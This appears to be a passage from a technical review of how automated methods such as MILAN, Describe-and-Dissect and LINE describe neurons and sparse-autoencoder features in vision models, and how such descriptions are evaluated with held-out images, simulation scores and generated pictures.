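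A method can raise AUROC without fixing this error because a picture generated from the description usually includes the background too. "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" will produce a picture with a branch, which will activate a feature for branches. This may also be why heatmaps beat masks on AUROC even though they lead to many more animal descriptions. For this feature, the combined method gave a better answer, "Flowering tree branch".

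The technique only works if the model that writes the descriptions contains the encoder under study. It wouldn't work with a closed model such as GPT-4o, or for a classifier that isn't part of any vision-language model.

### Grids, sequences and order

The images can go into the prompt one after another or as a single picture divided into a grid. A grid takes less computation and works with models that accept only one image, but each exemplar gets fewer pixels. InternVL3's encoder takes images of 448 by 448 pixels. For nine exemplars, the difference would be:

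| | Nine separate images | One 3-by-3 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Width of each exemplar | 448 pixels | 149 pixels |
| Tokens per exemplar | 256 | About 28 |
| Width of one active patch, if the unit's map is 24 by 24 | 19 pixels | 6 pixels |
| Tokens in total | 2,304 | 256 |

Each token covers a square 28 pixels wide. In the grid, an active patch fills only about 5% of the area of one token, so the model would have great difficulty recognising it. The grid would be less of a problem for a unit that responds to whole scenes. Some models also lose less detail because they cut large pictures into tiles and encode each tile separately. Cropping the exemplars before arranging them also helps, but it removes their surroundings.

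Zhang and colleagues present their images as a series, which seems safer than a grid for small regions. Five separate images at this resolution take only 1,280 tokens, so saving computation is a weak reason to prefer a grid unless there are many thousands of features to describe.

The order of the images may bias the description, because models can give more weight to the first or last image. Five images have 120 possible orders, but trying three or four would be enough to expose a serious problem. Many models give slightly different answers each time even with the same input, so the comparison should include a few runs with the order unchanged. If shuffling changes the description much more than rerunning does, the description depends partly on the order.

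### Showing images that do not activate the unit

Every prompt in the table shows only images that activate the unit. For the unit that responds to grass near animals, this means no prompt includes an image of an empty lawn, which would rule out "grass" as the description.

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the neural code speak*, studied neurons in V1 and V4, two areas of the macaque visual cortex. They ran 1.2 million ImageNet images through a "digital twin" of each neuron, a network trained to predict its responses, and took the 15 images with the highest predicted responses and the 15 with the lowest. Gemini 3.0 Pro captioned these images and then used the captions to describe what drives the neuron and what suppresses it.

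They used captions because language models can compare and generalise across descriptions in ways "not readily available in pixel space". But the same two sets of images could be put directly into a vision-language model's prompt.

To test the descriptions, Lad and colleagues generated new pictures from them and used the twin to predict the neurons' responses. Pictures based on the suppressing descriptions pushed 97.6% of V4 neurons below the 5th percentile of their responses to natural images. The same was true of only 56% of neurons in V1, which handles simpler properties such as edges, and they suggest that language may be poorly suited to describing what suppresses those neurons. These results show that the low end of the ranking can be informative, but not whether the low-ranked images improved the descriptions of what activates a neuron.

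Their selection rule won't work for most SAE features, because a feature is at exactly zero on most images. The 15 lowest would be an arbitrary choice among thousands of ties. For the grass unit, they might be kitchens and cars, which don't help distinguish "grass" from "grass near animals" because neither label describes them. It would be better to choose the inactive images that most resemble the exemplars, for instance by CLIP similarity between images. This should find lawns without animals, and perhaps animals without grass.

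Another option is to show the model images with weak activations. These improved the model's predictions in Gu and colleagues' experiment with bird photographs, but the model made those predictions directly from the images, so a written description might not improve as much.

A rough calculation suggests that contrast images should help rule out properties the exemplars share by chance. Suppose a description could name 1,000 properties, each present in half of all images and independent of the unit. All five exemplars will share about 31 of them by chance (1,000 × 0.5⁵). If a property must also be absent from each of five contrast images, only about one remains (1,000 × 0.5¹⁰). Real properties are not independent. Contrast images chosen for their similarity to the exemplars would rule out accidental properties even more effectively, because they would share many of them.

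## Units whose top images show several different things

A mixed unit responds to several unrelated things, so its top images have no single theme. Xu and colleagues looked through the top 50 samples of neurons in LLaVA and found one that responds to people in some images and to brackets in others, and another that responds to both donuts and carrots. Most methods still produce one description for such a unit.

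### How the descriptions go wrong

Some descriptions name only part of what the unit responds to. One unit in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* responds to dog faces and cupcakes, but MILAN's description leaves out the cupcakes. For another unit, a person wrote "fruit, insects, food", while MILAN's description was "food". Human annotators also leave things out. For one unit, two annotators mentioned both plaid shirts and trees, while the third wrote "stripes and plaid shirts".

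Other descriptions are so general that they fit almost anything. Bai and colleagues report that Describe-and-Dissect gave the fallback label "patterned items" to a layer 3 neuron that was either mixed or uninterpretable. Very few photographs contain nothing patterned, so the label provides little information about the neuron and hides that it may be mixed.

A description can also name each thing, as "dog faces and cupcakes" does well, but a language model may instead invent a concept that covers both. This happened in LINE, a method by Zaigrajew and colleagues in which a language model proposes labels and an image generator draws pictures of each one. A label's score is the unit's mean activation on those pictures. For one neuron, "pool table" scored 0.88 and "weightlifting" scored 1.46. When asked to summarise the best labels, the language model answered "table-based exercise", which scored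 0.66. The neuron responded less to this concept than to either pool tables or weightlifting. This suggests that the phrase does not capture the neuron's broader meaning, though Zaigrajew and colleagues think it does.

### How the instructions push the answer

MILAN's instructions to annotators allowed for "several different things", so a captioner trained on their answers can learn to write lists. Describe-and-Dissect instead asks a language model for one label that fits most of the captions, so the model can leave out what only a minority of them mention.

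Labels with the same omission can get high ratings in Bai and colleagues' user study, because participants judged whether a description fits "most of the above 10 images". A label that covers six dogs and ignores four cupcakes meets that standard, and so does "patterned items". High ratings on this question are therefore weak evidence that a method handles mixed units well.

### Nine dogs and six cupcakes

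Suppose nine of a unit's 15 exemplars show dogs and six show cupcakes. The rest of this example is based on how the methods work, not on experimental results.

If a unit's top images show dog faces and cupcakes, MILAN could return either "dog faces" or "dog faces and cupcakes". Its weighted objective favors the longer description only if the images make "and cupcakes" probable enough. If "and cupcakes" normally follows "dog faces" once in 10,000 times, the captioner has to give it a probability of at least 16% (0.0001^0.2) given the images, ignoring the probability of stopping. MILAN's short descriptions suggest that it would often stop at "dog faces".

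Describe-and-Dissect would get about nine captions that mention a dog and six that mention a cupcake. "Dogs" fits 60% of the captions, which counts as most. "Dogs and cupcakes" fits them all and is within the five-word limit. A broader label like "textured objects" is also allowed. The prompt doesn't clearly favour any of these, so the answer may change from run to run.

A vision-language model usually receives only five exemplars. If dogs and cupcakes are ranked in random order, the top five will contain at least four dogs 29% of the time, and more cupcakes than dogs another 29% of the time. The description could therefore be "dogs" or "cupcakes" depending on small differences in activation. A prompt that requires a pattern present in every image would rule out both descriptions, leaving only a shared look such as "round shapes with dark spots".

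Grouping the exemplars first would give each method two sets of images, each with a single theme. All three methods should then return something close to "dog faces" for one set and "cupcakes" for the other, and the report on the unit could include the counts, nine and six. The drawback is that none of the methods would look for what dogs and cupcakes share.

### Keeping several descriptions

Describe-and-Dissect produces five candidate labels for each unit, and Bai and colleagues tested a version that keeps more than one. It takes the best-ranked candidates, and if two have a CLIP similarity above 0.81, it drops the lower-ranked one, along with any detail found only in that label. The threshold could also remove a label with a different meaning, since even the word "depictions" averaged a similarity of 0.79 to human descriptions.

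A more basic limit is that all five candidates come from a prompt that asks for a single label. If none of them mentions cupcakes, keeping all five won't help. The published examples don't settle whether the approach works on truly mixed units, because the extra labels seem mainly to describe further aspects of the same images. One neuron's labels cover polka dots and metal textures, and describe the textures as mostly black and white. Another's cover interior elements, also described as mostly black and white.

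Zaigrajew and colleagues tried joining LINE's three best labels with "AND". On a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the correlation between the neurons' activations and how well each photograph matched the label rose from 0.057 to 0.097. They didn't make this their main method because the joined labels can be complicated or consist of synonyms. LINE's search also tends to focus on one concept. In one example, after "weightlifting" scored well, most later proposals were about weights and bars rather than the pool table.

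"AND" is also the wrong logical relation for a mixed unit, which responds to either a dog or a cupcake alone. An image generator given "dogs AND cupcakes" may draw both in one picture, and a high activation on that picture wouldn't show that each activates the unit on its own. Methods that choose from a list of concepts can be more exact. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes two such methods. Compositional Explanations can return "cat OR dog", and Linear Explanations can return a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", which also indicates how strongly the unit responds to each.

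### Grouping the images before describing them

*NeuronScope* (2026) explains neurons in language models by breaking the text that activates a neuron into small pieces of meaning, clustering the pieces, and revising the explanations using the neuron's activations. For one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, the pieces formed several well-separated clusters. This result looks promising, but it doesn't show how well the approach would work on images.

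For a vision unit, one could turn each active region into a vector with an image encoder, cluster the vectors, and describe each cluster separately. Clustering 15 vectors takes almost no computation, but the describer has to run once per cluster, so describing a unit with two clusters takes about twice as much computation as describing a unit with one.

The hard part is deciding how many clusters there are. A clustering routine set to produce two groups will do so for any images, and could split 15 images of dogs into dark dogs and pale ones. Comparing the groups' descriptions afterwards would catch some of these mistakes, since two groups both described as "dogs" probably belong together.

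Grouping the images can also hide a property they share. Hernandez and colleagues describe dog faces and cupcakes as perceptually similar but fundamentally different. A unit that fires for both may detect a pale, round shape with dark spots rather than either object. An encoder like CLIP would separate the two by meaning, and the resulting labels would describe the photographs correctly without explaining why the unit fires. It therefore seems sensible to describe the whole set as well as each group, and to test whether the unit also fires for other objects that look similar.

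Grouping can only separate what is in the exemplar set. If cupcakes activate the unit a little less than dogs do, all 15 top images may show dogs. A selection rule such as Ψ, which favours active regions that fit one segment, may also remove some of the evidence before grouping.

### Letting the model decline

Declining to label a neuron is better than labelling it "patterned items" because the reader then knows that something is wrong. Many neurons may be better left unlabelled. When Bai and colleagues compared scoring functions, they left out neurons that the raters found uninterpretable. Only 276 of the planned 400 ratings remained, so the raters may have rejected about three neurons in ten, all of which Describe-and-Dissect would have labelled.

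Liao and colleagues' summarising prompt lets the model decline to name a theme, but it also allows up to two exceptions in ten, so mixed units are handled unevenly. If the top images show eight dogs and two cupcakes, the model should answer "dogs" and omit the cupcakes. With six dogs and four cupcakes, it should probably answer "no common characteristic", although both themes are clear.

A refusal can also be a mistake, because the model may only have failed to recognise some masked fragments. At layer 5, Liao and colleagues' two-step pipeline gave a description for 98.8% of features, while a single vision-language model given all the exemplars at once did so for 66.4%. For the Big Ben feature, the single model found no common characteristic in the pictures, but the pipeline described a tall clock tower.

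These rates count a feature as described if it has a summary of either its images or its text, so they don't show which approach is right more often. A pipeline that describes almost every feature may be describing some that it should leave undescribed.

Refusals would be more useful as a signal to group the exemplars and describe each group separately. If each group gets a clear description, the unit is probably mixed. If the groups also get refusals, the unit may have no theme that the model can recognise.

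### Describing SAE features in place of neurons

Researchers can also avoid mixed neurons by describing sparse autoencoder features instead. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) does this when comparing how well people can interpret different vision models, and Bai and colleagues call this approach a promising direction.

SAE features can still be mixed. Liao and colleagues show one that covers a park bench and some grass, though they don't count how many features are mixed. They report a monosemanticity score, which uses another model's embeddings to measure how alike the inputs that activate a feature are. For an ordinary SAE on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the scores were about 0.5 for images and 0.87 for text. They conclude that single-concept features are harder to learn for vision. Some of the gap may come from the measure, since ten uses of the word "socializing" are bound to look more alike than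 ten photographs of dogs.

The paper's structured SAE, trained with the segment penalty, was meant to reduce mixing. The table gives image scores for the ordinary SAE, then for the structured one. The last column combines the two groups, weighting each by its published share of the features.

| Layer | Features with image and text descriptions | Features with image descriptions only | Both groups |
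|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.510 → 0.546 | 0.495 → 0.517 | 0.507 → 0.538 |
| 10 | 0.501 → 0.534 | 0.487 → 0.445 | 0.498 → 0.489 |
| 15 | 0.492 → 0.518 | 0.479 → 0.441 | 0.488 → 0.473 |
| 20 | 0.490 → 0.501 | 0.470 → 0.454 | 0.484 → 0.481 |

Liao and colleagues emphasise the first group, which improved at every layer. But the image-only group got worse at three of the four layers and became much larger, so the overall score rose only at layer 5.

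They also report that, among the ordinary SAE's features with both image and text descriptions, a language model judged the two descriptions completely unrelated for between 67% and 71%. Even the structured SAE has a feature that responds to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text. Some of these mismatches must be errors in the descriptions, and a feature can have a single meaning within images while responding to something else in text. Still, we can't assume that an SAE feature stands for one thing.

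Training partly determines how much mixing remains. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained SAEs on a ResNet-18 and gave more weight to reconstructing the dimensions that were already consistent, which made the SAE features more consistent too. Sampling features at random may also understate the mixing. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found that the most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% on its test for a single meaning, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small and isn't specific to vision.

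Better measures of monosemanticity would help, because most existing scores rely on outside labels or embedding models. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs neither.

### Whether mixed units matter to the network

Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN's descriptions to test how much mixed units contribute to accuracy. They described every neuron in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and scored each description by the largest distance between any two of its word vectors. "Animals and vehicles" should score higher than "dogs and cats". They then deleted neurons 2% at a time, starting with the highest scores. Accuracy fell substantially less than when they deleted neurons in random order.

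This establishes that neurons with such descriptions matter less on average in this network, but whether mixed neurons matter less depends on the descriptions being right. If MILAN leaves out the cupcakes, a mixed neuron gets a low score and stays in the network until late in the test, and if it adds something that isn't there, a neuron with one clear meaning is deleted early. Random errors of this kind would mostly make the difference look smaller. A systematic error is more worrying, because if MILAN tends to write unrelated words when the exemplars have no theme, the test may have picked out neurons that do very little.

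High-scoring neurons are most common in late layers, while random deletion removes neurons throughout the network. Deleting random neurons from the same layers as the high-scoring ones would be a fairer comparison.

Other evidence supports MILAN's description of one neuron, which mentioned animals and vehicles. The neuron's output weights strongly influence the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". When Hernandez and colleagues pasted a military vehicle into a photograph that contained neither animals nor vehicles, the network classified the result as "amphibian". A mixed neuron can therefore cause strange errors even if deleting many such neurons barely reduces accuracy on ordinary photographs.

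## Checking a description on images the describer did not see

The exemplars of the unit that responds to grass near animals can't show whether "grass", "animals" or "grass around animals" describes it best. Distinguishing between these descriptions requires other images, such as an empty lawn or a cat on a sofa.

Oikarinen and colleagues treat a description as a prediction of when the unit is active, which can go wrong in two ways:

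- Recall is the share of activating images that fit the description.
- Precision is the share of images fitting the description that activate the unit.

Comparing a description with the top images measures only recall. In one example, a unit that fires on pets is tested on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The last column adds the F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

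| Description | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

If a unit responds to pets, "animal" is too general a description but can match "pet" on recall, and precision likewise fails to rule out "dog", which is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues tested real units by taking descriptions that suited them and making the descriptions too general. They did this by counting randomly chosen extra images as fitting until the number of fitting images had doubled. Recall didn't fall for any unit, but F1 fell for 99.8% of them.

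The top images also account for little of what a unit does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) removed the units of a ResNet-50 one at a time and measured the effect on the network's accuracy and loss for each ImageNet validation image. On average, the 15 images that activated a unit most contributed 0.26% of its total effect, and the top 2% of images contributed about 10%. One unit in a late layer fires most strongly on snow and skiing but also responds, more weakly, to dogs, so the description "snow" would fit all its top images but miss its response to dogs.

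### Sorting held-out images

In the simplest check, a judge, either a person or a model, looks at a shuffled set of new images, some of which activate the unit, and marks the ones that fit the description. The researcher then computes F1. One way to get new activating images is to take the top 30, give the describer every second one and keep the rest for the check. If the probe dataset includes crops, a crop and the photograph it came from should both go to the describer or both be held out. Otherwise the held-out images won't really be new.

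Suppose the check for the grass unit uses five activating images and five random images on which the unit is silent. Counting images directly,

F1 = 2 × (activating images accepted) / (2 × activating images accepted + silent images accepted + activating images rejected)

The description "animals" matches all five activating images and three silent ones, so its F1 is 10 / (10 + 3 + 0) = 0.77. The better description, "grass around animals," misses one activating image but matches no silent ones, so its F1 is higher, at 8 / (8 + 0 + 1) = 0.89.

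With so few images, the result could easily have been different. About 40% of ImageNet's classes are animals, so five random images will include at most one animal about a third of the time. "Animals" would then score at least 0.91. Using 50 images of each kind takes little extra work with an automatic judge and makes samples with so few animals much rarer.

More random images won't solve the next problem, which is that most of them are too easy. Few random photographs show a lawn, so "grass" could get a perfect score. Near misses are much more informative. The table replaces the five random images with ten near misses, five of them empty lawns and five of them animals indoors:

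| Description | Activating images accepted (of 5) | Random images accepted (of 5) | F1 | Near misses accepted (of 10) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 5 | 0.67 |
| Animals | 5 | 3 | 0.77 | 5 | 0.67 |
| Grass around animals | 4 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 |

One way to find near misses is to take the images that do not activate the neuron and pick those with the highest CLIP similarity to the description. If hundreds of these images clearly fit the description, it is too general.

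The F1 score also depends on the mix of images. If the grass unit fires on 1% of a large dataset and 40% of the images show animals, the precision of "animals" is at most 2.5% and its F1 is at most about 0.05, compared with 0.77 on a balanced set. An F1 score is therefore useful for comparing descriptions on the same images, but is hard to interpret by itself.

Batra and colleagues checked their SAE features this way, and it was the measure that heatmaps seemed to improve. The description "facing direction relations" scored 0.8. The activating samples came partly from VSR, the dataset about spatial relations, while the non-activating samples were random questions about images. A vaguer description such as "spatial relations between objects" might have scored just as well, because few of the random questions would be about positions. Non-activating samples about other relations, such as "beside"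 or "above", would have tested whether the feature is specifically about facing.

Held-out images from the same dataset can't show whether a unit also responds to things the dataset lacks. For example, the unit labelled "pool table" on ADE20k and "horse" on Pascal might pass this check on each dataset with a different description. The check will also miss the dogs that weakly activate the snow unit if all the activating images come from the top of the ranking. Including some lower-ranked images would help, but someone then has to choose the weakest activation that counts.

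### Predicting how strongly the unit fires

A simulation score avoids that cut-off. A model called the simulator receives the description and some new images, and predicts the unit's activation on each. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions s and the real activations a:

r = Σ (a_i − ā)(s_i − s̄) / √( Σ (a_i − ā)² · Σ (s_i − s̄)² )

The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The method comes from work on language models, where GPT-4 both described the neurons and predicted their activations.

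Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well different scoring measures ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, using units whose correct description is known, such as those in a classifier's last layer. Correlation did best, scoring 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for F1. But its score dropped to 0.66 when they computed the correlation on 25 top images and 25 random ones instead of the whole dataset. Including too many top images makes correlation behave more like recall, so it rates general descriptions too highly.

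Oikarinen and Weng ran the stricter version on vision units. They simulated each unit's activations with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, by estimating the probability that the unit's description fits each of 10,000 held-out ImageNet images. For units near the end of a ResNet-50, the activations simulated from MILAN's descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the real ones. Oikarinen and Weng's own method, which describes a unit as a weighted sum of several concepts, reached 0.38.

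They also replaced each unit's activations with rescaled predictions and measured how much this changed the network's loss. A score of 1 means the loss didn't change, and 0 means the predictions did no better than using the unit's average activation for every image. MILAN scored 0.014 and the weighted sums scored 0.073. By this measure, even the weighted sums captured very little of what a unit contributes to the network's performance.

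### Simulation scores for SAE features

Chiaburu and colleagues test the explanations that their language model writes from captioned grid cells with a simulation score. A language model receives the explanation and the captions of ten more images, five from the top ten and five random, with 16 cells per image. It predicts a whole number from 0 to 10 for each of the 160 cells, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the real values. Xu and colleagues earlier scored neurons in a similar way, but their simulator used the images instead of captions.

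The experiments covered 27 combinations of three datasets (bird photographs, 100 ImageNet classes and Caltech 101), three image encoders (DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP) and three kinds of SAE. The standard SAE discourages activity with a penalty, TopK keeps only the largest activations, and matching pursuit selects one feature at a time, each time to account for what the earlier ones left over. The average column weights all nine combinations for each SAE equally:

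| SAE | Share of features active | Average score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 0.26 | 0.15 and 0.35 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.08 | 0.02 and 0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.35 | 0.28 and 0.43 |

Most of these scores are low, although Chiaburu and colleagues tested only the 200 of 12,288 features with the highest average activation. The standard and TopK SAEs are also unusually dense. In the SAE that Zhang and colleagues trained on LLaVA, at most 0.2% of features can be active at once, so these two rows may be weak evidence about SAEs that sparse.

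They then compared the score with six measures that researchers commonly use for SAEs:

- how well the SAE reconstructs the encoder's activations
- the share of features that are active
- how far the features' directions lie from any real activation
- how similar the two most similar directions are
- how many pairs of features ever fire on the same image
- the monosemanticity score

Only three pairs of measures had a correlation above 0.6 or below −0.6, and only one of those correlations had the expected sign. The simulation score wasn't strongly correlated with any of the six. Its correlation with the monosemanticity score, calculated from the published averages, is about −0.33, although both are supposed to show whether a feature makes sense to people.

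These correlations compare averages for whole SAEs, so two measures could still agree about which features within one SAE are clearer. But the choice of measure can change the conclusion about whether an SAE helped. For the final layer of DINOv2 on bird photographs, the encoder's own units have a higher monosemanticity score than the SAE features (0.060 against 0.050) but a lower simulation score (0.28 against 0.35).

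Chiaburu and colleagues also used people's predictions for the branch and water features to check whether the simulation score reflects human judgement. The 16 participants who gave usable answers studied five images per feature, with each cell's activation marked as low, medium or high, then predicted the levels for the test images. The researchers left out six images on which the feature did not activate at all, since a correlation can't be computed for them. Across the other 14 images, the language model's score correlated with the participants' average score at 0.62 (p = 0.024, 95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

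This evidence is encouraging but limited. The model and the participants tended to find the same images easy or hard, but the comparison covered only two features, both with an obvious theme, so it can't show whether they would agree about which features are interpretable.

A description can also score well despite being wrong. The explanation "green vegetation" scored 0.76 for the feature that was as active on blue sky as on a leaf. The paper prints 11 of the 160 pairs of real and predicted activations. Six cells, apparently from a top image, have real values of 4 or 5, and the other five, apparently from a random image, have real values of 1 or 2. The language model's predictions for these 11 cells correlate with the real values at 0.94. Guessing one number for the first six cells and a lower number for the other five would have given 0.97. So a description can score well by separating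 active images from inactive ones, even if it is wrong about which part of the image matters. Computing the correlation within each top image as well would reveal this kind of mistake.

A low score is also ambiguous. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully tell whether it comes from an unclear feature, poor captions or poor predictions.

### Generating images from each candidate

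Image generators make it possible to test a description without finding suitable photographs. Bai and colleagues use this to choose between the five candidate labels that Describe-and-Dissect writes for each unit:

1. Stable Diffusion draws ten pictures from each label.
2. The network processes all 50 pictures, and the method ranks them by the unit's mean activation, with 1 for the strongest.
3. For each label, the method squares its five best ranks and averages them. Ranks of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 give 20.6, and lower is better.
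4. The labels get 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points in order of these averages. The method multiplies the points by the average CLIP similarity between the label's pictures and the unit's exemplars, and keeps the label with the highest product.

The second-placed label would need a similarity a third higher to tie with the first, so the unit's activations probably determine which label ranks first in most cases.

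People rated the chosen labels at 3.97 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.84 for the first label the language model wrote. The study covered 50 units in each of four layers, with two ratings per unit. The ratings rose from 3.77 to 4.00 in layer 2, from 4.00 to 4.24 in layer 3 and from 4.02 to 4.13 in layer 4, but stayed at 3.54 in layer 1. Bai and colleagues suggest that the candidates for layer 1 are too alike for the choice to matter. In a separate test, the exact scoring rule made almost no difference, and averaging the ranks did as well as the full formula.

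The gain is small, but the ratings may not show the main benefit. Raters who judge a label by how well it fits the top images, as in Bai and colleagues' larger study, can't tell whether it also fits images that don't activate the unit. Pictures generated from the label can reveal this. If the label is "grass", many of the pictures will be empty lawns, which won't activate the grass unit.

Generated images are much less useful for detecting a label that is too narrow. Images generated from "cows on grass" would activate the unit every time, even though it also responds to sheep and dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that checks based on generated images favour overly specific descriptions, because nobody knows which of the other images also contain the concept. The ranking also always produces a top label, even if none of the five labels yields images that activate the unit much. Comparing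 the activations for the top label's images with those for the exemplars and for random photographs would show whether the label describes the unit well.

### When the describer and the judge share a mistake

Suppose a vision-language model mistakes close-ups of brass tubing for noodles, and so describes a unit for brass instruments as "noodle dishes". If the same model then judges the held-out images, it will make the same mistake, accepting the ones with brass instruments and rejecting the random ones. A completely wrong description could then get an F1 score of 1.0. Near misses don't necessarily help, because the model may correctly recognise real noodles too. The researcher would have to notice that real noodles fit the description but don't activate the unit.

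For this reason, Oikarinen and Weng recommend using different models to describe and to simulate. They warn that a description could even work as a code that is meaningless to people but usable by both models. Their own describer and simulator were different versions of SigLIP, and they thought this similarity might have raised their method's scores. The method's advantage remained when they switched to a simulator from another model family, so the similarity probably doesn't explain most of it.

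Batra and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to write explanations and to predict activations from them, and Chiaburu and colleagues used the same Gemma model for both. Using a different simulator in place of Gemma would only partly separate the two steps, because both would still rely on captions from LLaVA. Suppose a feature responds to gravel, but LLaVA always captions gravel as "grass". The explanation will be "grass", and any language model given that explanation will correctly predict high activations for new images of gravel, because their captions will also contain "grass". A better test would give the explanation to a simulator that works directly from the images.

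Generated images give partial protection against a mistaken description, because the score comes from the unit's own activations. If a unit for brass instruments were labeled "noodle dishes", Stable Diffusion would draw noodles and the unit presumably would not activate. But the mistake could still remain if the generator shares it, or if every candidate label contains it.

Two models from different companies may also make the same mistake if they learned from similar images and captions. A sample of human judgements is the best safeguard, and it doesn't need to be large. If a describer gets one description in ten badly wrong and the automatic judge misses all these errors, a person who checks 30 randomly chosen descriptions against new images has a 96% chance of coming across at least one.

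## Choosing a method by measured quality and cost

Describe-and-Dissect does best when people judge descriptions against a unit's top images. When the evaluation also includes other images, methods that pick a label from a list often do as well or better and take far less computing time. Most of the comparisons cover only the last layers of image classifiers, so they are weak evidence about early layers and SAE features.

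### Ratings against the top images

Bai and colleagues compared four methods on 800 units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 200 units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, with equal numbers from each of four layers. Two of the methods, Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect, choose labels from a list, while the other two generate free text. For each unit, three people on Mechanical Turk looked at ten top images, rated the four descriptions from 1 to 5 and picked the best.

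| Method | Rating, ResNet-50 | Picked as best | Rating, ResNet-18 | Picked as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.7% | 3.33 | 12.6% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% | 3.14 | 13.3% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% | 3.52 | 19.4% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.9% | 4.14 | 54.7% |

Chance can't explain a lead this large, because the standard errors are all below 0.06, but bias might explain part of it. Ranking the images by mean activation probably hurt MILAN, though not CLIP-Dissect, which uses the same rule. But the ten images were the ones Describe-and-Dissect had selected for itself, and they could include crops, which the other methods hadn't used. Describe-and-Dissect also produces its descriptions by summarising captions of much the same images the raters saw. The study therefore shows that it summarises top images well, which is only part of describing a unit.

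Bai and colleagues kept a response only if the description picked as best also had the highest rating, or tied for it. This check removed 27% of the responses. Someone answering at random would pass it 36% of the time, so if all the discarded responses came from such people, about a fifth of the remaining ones would be random too. Random answers bring the methods' averages closer together, so they would make Describe-and-Dissect's lead look smaller than it is.

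### Units with a known answer

Bai and colleagues also compared Describe-and-Dissect with MILAN on the ResNet-50's 1,000 output units, where the class names are the correct answers:

| Measure | MILAN | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.708 | 0.760 |
| mpnet similarity | 0.279 | 0.459 |
| BERTScore | 0.821 | 0.829 |

The comparison excludes Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect because they choose from a list of labels, which can contain the class names. The result is good evidence that Describe-and-Dissect names objects better than MILAN, but not that it describes textures or relations better, because every correct answer in this test is the name of an object.

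In another test, they took class names from other datasets and matched each one to the layer 4 unit with the most similar description. They then measured how well that unit's average activation separated the class from the rest, using the AUC (the same measure as AUROC, where 0.5 is chance). The average AUC on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Places365 was 0.59, 0.65 and 0.65 with MILAN's descriptions, and 0.70, 0.74 and 0.71 with Describe-and-Dissect's.

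This is stronger evidence than the ratings because it depends on how the unit responds to a set of new images. When several units shared the closest description, Bai and colleagues averaged their scores. MILAN gives many units the same generic description, so averaging probably lowered its score, but a search that returns twenty units for "animals" is also less useful.

### Pictures generated from the description

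The *CoSy* benchmark uses Stable Diffusion XL to generate images from each description, then computes the AUC of the unit's activations on those images against its activations on ordinary photographs. As a check, the researchers tested output units. The correct class names scored 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen class names scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

The main comparison covers 50 units from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. It includes INVERT, which picks the label whose images a unit best separates from all others in a labelled dataset. MILAN's AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.65, so its descriptions did little better than random class names. CLIP-Dissect's AUC ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 and INVERT's from 0.73 to 0.96.

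Part of the gap comes from the test. MILAN's descriptions included "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", which are hard for an image generator to draw. "Nothing" is a useless description anyway, but "white areas" could be correct and still get a low score. INVERT has an advantage because it chooses its labels by maximising AUC, the measure used to score it. The vocabularies for CLIP-Dissect also included the class names of the dataset each network was trained on, which helps when describing units just before the output layer.

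*CoSy* doesn't cover Describe-and-Dissect, but Zaigrajew and colleagues later tested it the same way when they evaluated their own method, LINE. They removed the added class names from CLIP-Dissect's vocabulary. They also computed simulation scores on real photographs, using SigLIP to predict the activations from the label. The table averages their results for four convolutional networks, with 100 units in each. It omits two vision transformers because a bug in Describe-and-Dissect's cropping code affected that method's results on them.

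| Method | AUC on generated pictures | Correlation on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.056 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.89 | 0.032 |
| INVERT | 0.84 | 0.033 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.83 | 0.058 |

Describe-and-Dissect ranks last on generated pictures but narrowly first on real photographs. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute its low AUC to cropping, which they think produces unrecognisable fragments and so leads to broad labels such as "various perched creatures". Broad labels could explain the difference in ranking. If a unit responds to one kind of bird, many generated pictures of perched creatures won't activate it, but the label may also fit real photographs that activate it weakly, which count in the correlation. All the correlations are tiny, though, so none of these labels predicts much of what the units do.

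LINE's AUC is probably somewhat inflated, because LINE searches for labels whose Stable Diffusion XL pictures strongly activate the unit, and the test uses the same generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its average AUC over all six networks fell from 0.95 to 0.93, still well above the other methods.

One version of LINE skips the language model and keeps the best label from its starting list of ImageNet class names. Its AUC on generated pictures was 0.90, but its correlation on real photographs was 0.045, almost the same as the full method's 0.047. The language model's proposals, which supplied the final label for about a quarter of the units, therefore helped much more with generated pictures than with real ones.

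### Comparisons that use all the images

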